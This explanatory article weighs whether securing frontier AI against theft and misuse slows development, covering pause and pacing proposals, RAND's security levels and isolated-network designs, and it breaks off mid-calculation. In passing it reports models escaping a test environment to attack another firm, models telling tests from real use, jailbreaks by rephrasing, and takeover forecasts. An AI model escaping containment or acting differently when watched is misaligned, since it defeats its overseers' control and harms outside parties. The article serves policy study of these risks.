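# Can AI development be secured against misuse and theft without slowing it?

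## What is the difference between pausing, pacing, securing and safeguarding AI?

A handful of companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. These models can write software, carry out long computer tasks with little supervision, and find security flaws in other people's programs. These abilities make them worth stealing and easy to misuse. Companies and governments have responded by restricting access to files and data centres, filtering customers' requests, and isolating models during testing. Other proposals, prominent since 2023, would go further by slowing the development of stronger models or stopping it for a time.

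People disagree about whether the first kind of protection can work without slowing development. This is partly because "security", "safety" and "slowing down" each cover several different measures, which apply at different stages of making a model.

### How companies build a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model that is among the most capable of its time. It is a neural network, a large web of simple processing units, and its weights are the numbers that set the strength of each connection between those units. Training adjusts the weights until the network performs well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A thief who copies the trained weights has the model and avoids nearly all of that cost.

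Development begins with pretraining, the largest stage, in which the developer trains the network on huge collections of text and other data. This takes an enormous amount of compute, meaning chips, data centres and the calculation they supply. Later, in reinforcement learning, the developer sets the model tasks and rewards it for completing them well. The company's staff then usually use the model internally before the company releases it. Most leading American developers keep the weights on their own computers and sell access, while some companies publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download.

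Pretraining once supplied most of the improvement from one model to the next. By early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains came increasingly from later training stages and from extra compute at the time of use. Companies now also use their models internally for research on the next model. Rodriguez (2026), a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, cites OpenAI's figure that its AI agents do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work. A company can therefore hold back a release and still speed up development, because it is already using the unreleased model to help build the next one.

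### What each measure does

A pause halts the development of more capable models, for a fixed time or until certain conditions hold. Pacing slows the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Neither takes away the models people already use. Rodriguez points out that companies could stop building more powerful models tomorrow and the public could still use ChatGPT as before.

Security here means protecting weights, research secrets and compute from theft, tampering and unauthorised use. Guardrails, which many documents call safeguards, are measures such as refusals, filters and restricted access that stop a model's users from doing serious harm with it. Containment means keeping a model out of systems it hasn't been given access to.

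| Measure | Where it acts | What it changes | Whom it restrains | Harm it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Training of new models | Stops work on greater capability | Developers | Models that nobody yet knows how to control |
| Pacing | Training, and the use of AI in AI research | Slows that work | Developers | Capability outrunning safety work |
| Security | Every stage | Who can reach weights, secrets and chips | Thieves and spies, and in part the developer's own staff | Theft, tampering, unauthorised use |
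| Guardrails | Partly training, mostly release | What a user can get from the model | Users | Cyberattacks, weapons, fraud |
| Containment | Reinforcement learning, testing, internal use | What the model can reach | The model | Damage to systems outside the task |

Much of the argument about speed starts with the entry for security in the fourth column. Access controls meant to keep spies from model weights also hinder researchers who need those weights the same day.

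An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers combining safeguards during training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards, so that if one fails, it does less damage. This approach is called defence-in-depth.

Rodriguez distinguishes two kinds of rules for slowing AI development, checkpoints and speed limits. Under a checkpoint, a company may keep building until a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a policy or law requires stronger protection. The company must then prove that it can control the model, or stop making it more powerful until it can. The halt might not be needed, or it might last several years. A speed limit applies from the start, for instance as a cap on training compute that rises gradually.

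Some people use "pacing" to mean something milder. An opinion piece in the Observer argues that investment and research should continue at full speed, with stronger checks before companies release their models, much as regulators test new drugs before pharmacies sell them. Under the definitions above, this is a control on release. It can protect the public from a badly tested product, but it does little about a model that the company is already using internally to develop the next one.

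### One model, four cases

Suppose a company has just trained a model that is very good at breaking into computer systems.

In the first case, thieves get into the company's servers and copy the weights. Security could have stopped them. Most of the guardrails stay behind, because the filters run on the company's computers. Any refusals trained into the model travel with the weights, but the thieves can try to train them out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same weakness in open-weight models: nobody can recall them, their safeguards are easier to remove, and people can run them without monitoring. A pause that began after training would not have helped, since the weights already existed. Rodriguez raises this as a problem with checkpoints, which usually take effect only when a model is already close to dangerous. An earlier pause would have prevented the theft, but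 only because there would have been no weights to steal.

Securing a model's weights does not stop a paying customer from asking the model to break into a hospital's network, because the customer has a valid account and doesn't need the weights. Guardrails are meant to prevent this kind of misuse. The model may refuse, a filter may block the request, or the company may have reserved the strongest hacking functions for customers it has vetted. These measures can fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. It also reports that criminal groups and attackers with links to states were already using general-purpose AI in their operations, and that in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

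Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, resembles both theft and misuse. A customer who does it copies part of the model's ability, as a thief would, but does so by using the model rather than by taking its weights. Both security staff and the people who run the filters therefore have a reason to care about it.

The third case has no human wrongdoer. During a test, the model escapes the company's closed environment and attacks another firm's machines. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its own models had done much the same to the startup Hugging Face. Containment addresses this directly. Security against outsiders is not designed to keep a model in, but it shares tools with containment, such as network barriers and access limits, so work on one can help the other. Alignment, the effort to make a model act as its developers intend, should make an attempt less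 likely. Its success is hard to check, however, because some models can tell tests from real use, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found had become more common.

In the last case, the model's weights are safe, its filters hold and it stays where the company put it, but the company uses it to build a much more capable successor within a few months, before anyone has worked out how to test or contain the new one. Security doesn't prevent this, because the developer is entitled to use its own model and chips. Either development has to slow down or safety work has to speed up. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, which an Anthropic employee wrote in a personal capacity, calls the first option "capability restraint" and lists it among its "security factors", alongside safety progress and risk evaluation. This is a much wider use of "security" than the one in the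 table. The essay argues for restraint because safety progress takes time, and developers need enough progress at each stage to make the next stage's models safe. It is also quite hopeful about using AI to speed up alignment research, which would reduce the restraint required.

### From a six-month pause to pacing

The modern public argument over slowing AI development began on 22 March 2023 with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology. The letter, which drew more than 31,000 signatures, asked all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover all the key companies, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Companies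 and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules.

The proposed pause was narrower than many people assumed. A week after the letter, the institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that the pause would affect only a very small pool of developers and would not affect products already on the market or most AI research. It suggested setting the limit by the amount of computation in a training run, which most researchers then considered a good proxy for a model's power. That proxy has become less reliable because more of the gains now come after pretraining. Rodriguez compares a compute cap to a limit on a car's fuel, which works until engineers build a more efficient engine.

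The Future of Life Institute's letter hardly mentioned theft. Its closest reference was a request for watermarking and similar systems that would, among other things, help track leaked models. But the letter did contain an early version of pacing. The institute quoted OpenAI's view that the most advanced developers might at some point need to limit the growth of compute for new models, and replied that this point had come.

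By 2026 several of the companies had moved towards the idea of a pause, if not the word. Metz and Ghaffary, in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, quote Anthropic as arguing in June that the world would benefit from an "option to slow or temporarily pause" dangerous work. In July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, asked the US government to help develop the tools for pacing. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) saw the word "pacing" as one of the statement's key moves, because it set the request apart from older terms such as "pause", "slowdown" and "shutdown" and allowed people who disagreed about those to sign.

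Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took up the phrase in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build more capable successors. This process is called recursive self-improvement, and in its full form no human takes part. Amodei feared that it could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the results. The second reason was the Hugging Face incident. He granted that it hurt no one and did minimal economic damage, but he worried that a group of agents with the same bad behaviour and more ability might, within 6 to 12 months, take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The incident can support only the part of this forecast about behaviour.

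In 2023, Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense. The open letter's signatories had a plan for their six-month pause, but he thought the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that there is a great deal to learn from current models, and that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. According to The Indian Express, he would also use the time for testing, more careful operations, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

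Amodei writes in the essay that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wants companies to take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. The plan starts with embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access like an employee's, and Anthropic committed to that step at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach terms with authoritarian ones. The essay also calls for security. The Indian Express lists stronger protection against model theft and measures against unauthorised distillation among the steps meant to keep China from catching up while American companies slow down.

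The reception showed how far opinion had moved. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* records support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, who had signed the 2023 letter. But "pacing" is hard to define, so people can endorse the word without agreeing on what it means. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier whose pace is in question, though he still preferred "pacing" to "pause".

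Pausing and pacing also overlap more than their definitions suggest. A company that holds back one training run for a few weeks while its other research continues has paused the run and paced itself. Even Amodei's plan includes a pause. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes the plan's global step as four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. Two months later, he sounded more firmly opposed to pausing. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and he believes that safe development is possible.

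In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees with Amodei and wants a pause on AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Much of their disagreement is about how long alignment will take. Amodei thinks a year or two could help a great deal, while Lifland thinks that making the risk very small needs many years, far longer than the American lead over China.

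### Three meanings of "separate"

The claim that security is separate from speed can mean any of three things, and evidence for one does not support the others.

Two measures have separate purposes if they guard against different harms. In the four cases, this is mostly true of security and slowing down. Securing a server does not delay a successor model that would arrive too soon, and weights that already exist can still be stolen under a slower timetable. The purposes overlap somewhat, though, since *Pacing the Frontier* gives the development of security measures as one reason the world might need more time.

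Security is separate from speed in practice if the next model is ready on the same date, and is just as capable, with the protection as without it. Security could slow development even if that is no part of its purpose. The engineers who harden a data centre might otherwise have been preparing a training run, and researchers who must wait for permission to use the weights run fewer experiments. Defining terms can't settle how large these effects are, or whether they delay the next model at all, because those are factual questions about schedules and budgets.

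Two measures are separate if a government or company can adopt one without the other. A law could require developers to secure their model weights without limiting how fast they develop AI, or cap training compute without requiring any security. Lawmakers can also tie the two together. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that in November Amodei proposed barring developers from training or releasing models above certain capability thresholds unless their safety and security measures had improved to match. Such a rule would stop only the developers whose protections were inadequate, until they improved them.

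## Why do some people say that security does not affect speed?

People who describe AI security as "orthogonal" to speed mean that a company can protect its models as heavily as it likes and still finish the next one on the same date. A weaker claim is that security does slow development, but by little enough to be worth it. Both claims favour more security, so it is easy to shift from one to the other in an argument. The difference matters when a protection would cause a long delay, because only someone who holds the weaker claim has to decide how much delay is too much.

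Some people argue that security does not slow AI development because securing AI and slowing it down have different aims, and different people do the security and development work. They also argue that money can buy the protection, and that a theft or disaster would delay development more than preventing it would.

### Testing the premises

The easiest argument to accept is that security isn't meant to affect speed. In *Why Security Comes First*, a post written shortly before the Trump administration took office in January 2025, Miles Brundage roughly distinguishes security, which protects AI from theft and tampering, from safety, which prevents accidents. Neither aim concerns the speed of development, but a measure can cause delays without being meant to, just as airport baggage screening exists to catch bombs but still makes people miss flights.

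Security and research are at least partly the work of different people. A company's security engineers lock down servers while its researchers plan experiments, and the company can hire more security engineers without losing any researchers. After Amodei's September essay, Global Security Mag collected comments from security practitioners, many of them at firms that sell security products. Eric Capuano of Black Hills Information Security argued that companies needn't wait for Washington before controlling their AI agents, because "the fixes aren't new". He would give each agent its own identity and the fewest permissions it can work with, block its outgoing network traffic by default, and log everything it does. A security team could set up most of this without delaying a training run. But Capuano also wants a person to approve anything that deletes data, moves money or touches a live system,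 until the agent has a long enough record. Ryan McCurdy of the software firm Liquibase warned in the same collection that requiring human approval for every decision defeats much of the purpose of using agents.

Security would burden researchers too. *Implications of the AI security gap* (2025), an essay by a member of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, describes how they would work under security strict enough to stop a foreign state. Fewer people could use the newest model. Staff would wait for approval before running some experiments, and they couldn't run others at all, because the exported data might reveal too much about the weights. They would hear less about other teams' results and have fewer colleagues to discuss ideas with. The author predicts that if a security team simply announced such a system, it would collapse under requests for exceptions from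 people trying to get useful work done. Safety research might suffer more than capability research, because so much of it involves testing how the most capable model available reacts. These are one person's predictions, not measurements, but they are specific, and they make it hard to believe that a security team could bear the whole burden.

Money buys a good deal of protection. Situational Awareness' *lock down the labs*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, points to trading firms that keep their secrets even though an employee could give them away in an hour's conversation. He thinks AI companies could easily match that standard, but argues that they would need the government's help to stop a determined Chinese effort. The government can vet staff intensively, threaten leakers with prison and draw on its intelligence agencies' knowledge of attacks by states.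 He cites a security expert's estimate that even after an all-out private effort, China could probably still steal the weights if that were its top priority.

More money also can't eliminate all of the delay. Aschenbrenner expected the infrastructure for protecting weights to take years, because engineers would have to redesign data centres and hardware and then learn from several rounds of mistakes. Brundage similarly argued that much of security involves physical things such as chips and buildings, which people can't improve as quickly as software. He hoped the experts' estimates would prove too pessimistic, as early estimates for COVID vaccines had, but admitted that he had no solid basis for this.

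The last premise is that a successful theft would do more damage than the delay from security. Situational Awareness contains the best-known version of this argument. Aschenbrenner wrote that American companies were well ahead in research, and that a country that keeps its advantage while working at 90% speed is better off than one that works at full speed and loses everything to theft. Suppose, for illustration, that a country is 52 weeks ahead of its rival, strict security would reduce that lead by five weeks, and a successful theft would eliminate it. If the chance of theft is 50% without the extra security, the country can expect to keep 26 weeks on average. With the security, it would keep 47 weeks if no theft succeeded, so it does better on average as long as the chance of theft falls below about 45%. Even security that often fails could reduce the chance of theft by those five percentage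 points.

Aschenbrenner calls the situation a tragedy of the commons, because a 10% slowdown could still hurt one company against its American competitors even though the country would gain if all of them accepted it. He also predicts that the government will eventually insist on strict security, and that companies starting from nothing will then lose far more time than those that improved their security step by step.

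This premise can support only the weak claim, because it assumes that prevention takes time. The strongest advocates of security tend to agree. Brundage says that taking security seriously will sometimes bring "delays and costs", which he expects the country to recover by keeping its lead. The Apollo author thinks that strict security would slow research "a lot" and considers this a minimal sacrifice for anyone building technology that might cause extreme harm.

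The statements closest to the strong claim are about other kinds of protection. According to the Observer column, industry-led testing "would not necessarily slow the pace of development", but those tests control release and do not prevent theft. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, write that with the right preparation society might manage the risks of automated AI research while capabilities progress faster than they do today. They also want the United States to prepare for possibly having to slow down. In a follow-up, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues choose measures partly because they impose little burden. Each should target only those development activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and should either impose little burden or bring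 clear benefits even if the feared risks never appear. This is a sensible way to act on the weak claim because it involves checking the burden of each measure instead of assuming that there is none.

### When security work delays a training run

Whether security delays the next model depends largely on what else the company is waiting for. Project planners use the term critical path for the chain of tasks that fixes a project's finishing date. Suppose a company is preparing a training run. Collecting data, testing code and installing chips will take D weeks, the security work will take S weeks, and both begin on the same day. If the company won't start training until both are finished, security delays the run by

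max(0, S − D) weeks.

If D is 20 weeks, security work that takes 14 weeks causes no delay, because the engineers finish six weeks before anyone needs the result. If the work takes 26 weeks, training starts six weeks late. The table shows two variations, again with made-up numbers.

| Situation | Other preparation | Security work | Delay to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security finishes first | 20 weeks | 14 weeks | None |
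| Security finishes last | 20 weeks | 26 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Security finishes last, but began 6 weeks early | 20 weeks | 26 weeks | None |
| Security borrows engineers from the other preparation | 23 weeks instead of 20 | 14 weeks | 3 weeks |

Security work doesn't slow development when it is one-off, fits into time the company would have spent anyway, and doesn't take people away from other tasks. Other security work can. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its biggest training run in 2026 for a few weeks, partly to tighten security.

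The third row best supports the strong claim, because it suggests that a company can avoid almost any delay by starting early enough. The company might have to start very early, however, because Brundage expects secure chips and data centres to take longer to build than the time between model generations. If the hardware took two years and the rest of the preparation six months, a company that began both together would have to wait an extra year and a half for the hardware or train without its protection. To avoid that choice, it would have to start on the hardware a year and a half before the other preparation, without knowing how capable the model would be or what protection it would need. Some companies will underestimate the protection they need, and others may spend heavily on protection that turns out to be unnecessary.

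The formula is based on security work that eventually ends, but much of that work is ongoing. If security checks make every experiment take 5% longer, and the pace of experiments limits progress, a year yields 12 ÷ 1.05, or about 11.4 months of work. That is a loss of roughly two and a half weeks a year, so after about two and a half years the total loss equals the six-week delay in the table. The loss would be smaller if the company's researchers were mostly waiting for chips, since they could do the security paperwork while they waited.

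The slowdown could also be much larger. The Apollo author warned that under strict security, researchers might not be allowed to use the newest models to speed up their own work, and predicted that this would matter more as the models improved, which they have done a great deal since. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, estimated in late 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. (Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the figures from Lifland.) Researchers barred from the newest model would still have older ones, so they wouldn't lose all of that gain, but losing even a modest part of it would slow them more than a 5% delay to experiments.

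Security might even speed up development. In a short forum comment, *Securing AI Labs could actually make things worse*, Peter Jordan imagines a world where anyone can steal any model. Few people would pay to train one, because nobody could profit much from it. If theft were impossible, whoever first built a sufficiently powerful model could dominate everyone else, so developers would have a strong reason to hurry. This reasoning is sound at the extremes but probably matters less in between, since companies were already investing enormous sums when, by Aschenbrenner's account, their security was barely better than a startup's.

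### A model that its own developer cannot control

People who want a pause can grant that security is separate from speed, but reply that it also doesn't address the danger that worries them most, a model that its own developer can't control. Nate Soares, in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, argues that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques, the most likely outcome is that everyone dies. Protecting the weights from theft doesn't answer his argument, which doesn't depend on who holds them. A smaller example is *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* by danielms (2026), who supports stopping frontier development and works at a company that serves open-weight models. danielms sees recursive self-improvement at the leading companies as the urgent threat, and says that stopping it does not require a ban on open-weight models.

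The objection is largely right, but security gives some protection against loss of control. In *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that companies need to treat the models in their data centres as a new kind of insider threat, like an employee who might turn against them. Aschenbrenner calls security the first line of defence against misaligned AI, and suggests building and testing dangerous models on machines with no connection to outside networks. The Apollo author notes that a company may rely on one AI model to watch another for bad behaviour. Good security makes it harder for a saboteur to corrupt the monitoring model's training data, which could let the other model act unchecked.

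These measures control what a model can access, but they don't ensure that it pursues the goals its developers intended. A company that completely isolated its best model would also get little use from it. The model's advice, code and research have to reach people, who must then decide whether to trust them.

Paul Christiano is worried about both problems, and his proposal ties security to speed. He heads the Alignment Research Center, led alignment work at OpenAI and headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and he recently joined OpenAI's board. Speaking for himself in a November interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the chance of superintelligence, meaning systems much better than humans at almost everything, within a year at about one in three if nobody slowed down. He thought the risk of AI taking over within the year was nearer 10% than 1%, and well above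 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. He also thought no single current approach to alignment had better than even odds of letting people control such a system.

In Patel's summary, Christiano wants AI companies to pause further algorithmic progress, meaning better methods for building models, until they can secure their weights and research secrets, because weak security would make it very hard to slow down later. If a company built a very powerful model and held it back for safety reasons, someone might well steal the model or the techniques for making it. As Zvi Mowshowitz paraphrases it in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the company would then be in a close race against someone even less able to proceed safely, and could no longer stop.

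Christiano would therefore deliberately put security on the critical path. Under his proposal, security work would no longer fit within the time needed for other preparation, so each week it takes would delay algorithmic progress by a week. Some company policies contain a conditional version of this idea. As a speaker explains in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, another FAR.AI talk, a company that makes such a commitment halts work on stronger capabilities if it isn't ready to implement the protections that the commitment requires.

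Christiano's urgency depends on his timeline, which he says changed in the previous two months because of how well AI was doing at research in mathematics and computer science and because of the reports about Anthropic's faster progress. Fist and Khan, writing before those reports, thought it was still unclear how automation would affect the speed of progress, and noted that shortages of computing power or diminishing returns might keep growth at its existing rate. The METR estimate counts against growth staying at that rate, though its range is wide enough that people can still disagree about how fast progress will be over the next year.

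### Would stopping be possible, or worth it?

Much of the interest in the orthogonality argument comes from a wish to avoid slowing AI down by mistake. Katja Grace (2026), in the LessWrong post *Live disagreements with people around me*, argues that this worry is badly out of proportion, because stopping dangerous AI soon matters vastly more than making sure not to stop AI too much. She says badly designed regulation will very often do its harm by slowing AI unintentionally, which she considers a minor harm. On this view, a security rule that accidentally delayed AI by a few months would do little damage, so it hardly matters whether the strong claim about security is true.

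Grace also doubts that a halt would last extremely long. She compares people who fear this to someone on fire who doesn't want the flames put out, in case they can never get warm again. She argues that people will not forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe.

In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026), a pseudonymous contributor to the same forum, thinks that AI development might never resume after a pause. The author attributes the recent speed of progress to a self-reinforcing surge of investment, and argues that a pause would scare investors away, leaving only the slow general improvement of computer chips to drive AI forward. The author considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction. This answers Grace's analogy, because remembering that AI is valuable doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay to restart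 it. But the author is quick to assume that a halt in funding would last. Investors have returned to AI after earlier slumps, and companies would still have existing models to sell.

That last point also means people would lose fewer benefits in the meantime. Rodriguez argues that today's models alone could transform science and medicine, and that researchers could keep studying them during a halt. People would still lose some benefits, though. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. He still wants companies to slow down, and although he opposes stopping, he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

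The other common answer is that no company or country can stop alone. Scott Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, would prefer a global pause, but opposes the view that a careful company must stop even if its rivals don't. If the race continues, he argues, careful companies should keep their lead and use that time for alignment research at the last moment, when they can study models on the brink of superintelligence. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that a company could stop first, move its staff to alignment and product work, and resume if the others failed to follow. It would lose some time but would not have to give up the race for good. The pause that Lifland and his colleagues want is also conditional. If talks with China fail and China seems determined to race, they say, the United States should resume as slowly as it can without falling behind.

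## What does it take to protect models and computing hardware from theft?

The measures a company needs to protect its models and hardware depend mostly on whom it wants to keep out. Basic security practices, such as prompt software updates and a second step at login, stop most amateurs. Stopping an intelligence agency that has made the theft a priority may take new chips, new buildings and a different way of doing research.

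### Who might steal a model

Criminals might steal a model to sell it or to use it without its filters. A company's employees and contractors have access that outsiders don't, and one of them might steal out of greed, anger or fear. States have the most money and patience, and a stolen model could help both their armed forces and their AI developers. These groups overlap, because an intelligence agency can bribe or threaten an employee, or get one of its own people hired.

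Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND (2024), an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* and listed 38 ways someone might get at a model's weights. Attackers may exploit software flaws, take over an employee's account, find a forgotten copy on a poorly protected machine, enter the building, compromise a supplier or recruit an insider. Blocking one route doesn't block the others, so a company that guards its main data centre perfectly can still lose the model if a researcher has left a copy somewhere else.

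The experts largely agreed on what criminals can do and that insiders are a serious risk, but they disagreed much more about what states can do. RAND judged that eight of the routes were probably feasible only for capable state attackers, but warned that its estimates might be too low because most such operations never become public.

### RAND's five levels

RAND turned these estimates into a scale of five security levels, which companies and governments have since used. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

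| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and attackers who try everyone at random | Software updates, two-step login, basic encryption of weights |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks of moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, logs of sensitive actions, tests by outside experts |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few central copies, software that makes copying hard, two-person approval, background checks, two independent layers of defence |
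| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Physically separate storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption during use, four independent layers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated networks, supervised access for everyone, very few trusted suppliers, eight independent layers |

A layer counts as independent if the security team believes it would hold even if all the others failed. The number of independent layers rises steeply because the best attackers probably know of flaws that nobody else has found.

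RAND offered the levels as benchmarks, not as a standard that a company could pass or fail. The experts agreed less about the higher levels. Some thought level three would be enough to stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

RAND expected that companies could carry out most of its urgent recommendations within about a year. It suggested that the measures needed against the most capable attackers might take five years, until 2029, to develop and install. It also said that nobody could yet protect a model connected to the internet from such attackers.

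RAND's description of level four is hard to reconcile with the claim that security has no effect on speed. A company at that level gives its security team a veto over decisions about products and working conditions, and consistently puts security ahead of speed and flexibility. RAND says this requires far greater sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the lower levels do. Anyone who thinks level three is enough can avoid most of those sacrifices, so people disagree about speed partly because they disagree about how capable state hackers are.

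### Where companies stand

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These include more than 100 security controls meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers. That is closest to RAND's level three, although Anthropic listed more sophisticated insiders among the threats it still had to work on.

Anthropic introduced the controls before it had established that the model needed this much protection. It had seen when it released the previous model that a successor might need them, and it started early so that it could test and refine them before they became necessary. Starting early like this is the best way to keep security work from delaying development. Anthropic's announcement mentions no delay from the security work, but it also gives no figures for staff time, money or lost research, so outsiders can't tell how much of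 a burden the controls were.

Other companies had promised less. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* reviewed the policies that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published by 2025. Google DeepMind planned only security level two for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI did not commit to any specific security measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. The companies' defences may have been better than they promised, but outsiders could not count on that.

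According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, even the best current practice falls short of level five, and without a special effort, level five will probably arrive only after AI has automated AI research. The task force is a non-profit group that began in March 2025 to achieve it sooner. In her May 2025 talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart said the group had about 40 people and hoped to make level five possible within three years. By March 2026, its technical side alone had 100 people, including security engineers from frontier companies.

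That month the group published a first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft concentrates on the measures that take longest to put in place, such as secure buildings, suitable chips and staff vetting. It is meant to let companies reach level five by 2028 or 2029, about when RAND's five years would end. It is written mainly for a company close to fully automating its AI research, and it cites OpenAI's expectation that it will have automated researchers by 2028. If those dates hold, some company may have to choose between automating its research with weaker protection and waiting.

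The task force proposes doing the slow work now, so that a company can switch to level five within six months of deciding to. No company has tested that six-month goal. Even if it proves realistic, a company that decided four months before its next training run would have to delay the run by two months or start it without level-five protection.

Work on the lower levels continues too. A workshop agenda from NIST (2026), the US standards agency, lists a talk on a RAND standard for level three alongside one on the level five draft. RAND has also extended its scale from weights to research secrets, which Paul Christiano wants companies to secure before they make further algorithmic progress. These secrets are harder to protect than weights. As RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains, a research method exists in code, documents, messages and people's heads, so a company can't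 lock it in one place, and an employee can sometimes give it away in a short conversation. Most of the controls below protect weights much better than they protect research secrets.

### Fewer people and two-person approval

If fewer people can reach the weights, fewer insiders can steal them and fewer accounts are worth hijacking. For level three, RAND recommends that at most 100 people be able to run their own code on the weights with limited output, at most 50 work with them freely on an isolated network, and at most 20 be able to copy them. RAND did not measure how many people a company needs. Some of its experts said that weights could never be secure unless companies cut access to a few tens of people. Others thought such a cut unnecessary or impossible.

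Everyone else would use the model through software that accepts a request and returns only an answer or a training signal. RAND thinks this greatly reduces the conflict between security and productivity. That seems right for many jobs, since someone testing how a model answers medical questions never needs to see its weights, but researchers who study what happens inside a model often do. RAND points out that popular software for debugging and interpretability gives full access to the weights, so using it would break RAND's rules. Those researchers would have to rebuild their tools or work in the isolated room, which supports the Apollo Research author's prediction that strict security might hurt safety research more than capability research.

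Two-person approval stops one dishonest employee, or a thief with one stolen account, from acting alone, but not two people working together. At level three, two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and security staff must review sensitive actions before they take effect, which RAND admits may cause a significant delay. Copying the full weights also requires a senior executive's consent. Level four adds a wait, such as 24 hours, before anyone can change the software that guards the weights, so an attacker who has taken over several employees' computers can't propose and approve a change overnight.

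A single 24-hour wait hardly matters to a project lasting months. But if a researcher needs ten changes to the protected software, and each depends on the result of the last, the waits add up to ten days. The total delay therefore depends on how often researchers have to change that software, and a company can reduce it by designing the software well at the start.

### Isolated networks

An isolated network has no connection to the internet or to the company's ordinary systems, so a hacker in another country can't reach it directly. Attackers have sometimes got into such networks, for instance with infected portable devices, so guards also have to control what people carry in and out.

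Thiergart and colleagues divide the isolated network into two parts. The most sensitive models train and run in "weight enclaves", where all code must pass tests and be digitally signed before anyone can run it. Researchers can't write code interactively there, trying a line, looking at the result and trying another. Elsewhere on the isolated network they can experiment more freely, and so can AI models, though only in confined environments. This arrangement keeps much of the speed of ordinary research, but only for work that doesn't need direct access to the best model's weights.

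Location may be a bigger problem. Each enclave has to sit in one building, and no network may connect it directly to another enclave. To move more data than the outgoing limit allows, staff would have to carry it on encrypted storage devices. Training one model across several sites requires the sites to exchange updates constantly, so according to the draft, such training might become impossible. The draft includes a speculative alternative, reinforcement learning in which the sites exchange updates once a day by physical delivery. It leaves open whether encrypted long-distance links could ever be safe enough. If they can't be, a company would need to fit its largest training runs into one place, however fast those runs grow.

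Isolation also conflicts with selling access to a model, because customers have to be able to send it questions. RAND therefore exempts models in public use from complete isolation and says that protecting them at level five needs more research. For now, level five makes the most sense for a model that a company uses only internally.

### Limits on outgoing data

Weights are large, which makes them slow to steal if only a little data can leave. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, or 2,000 gigabytes, and the company lets no more than 10 gigabytes a day out of the secure area. The whole model would take

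2,000 ÷ 10 = 200 days

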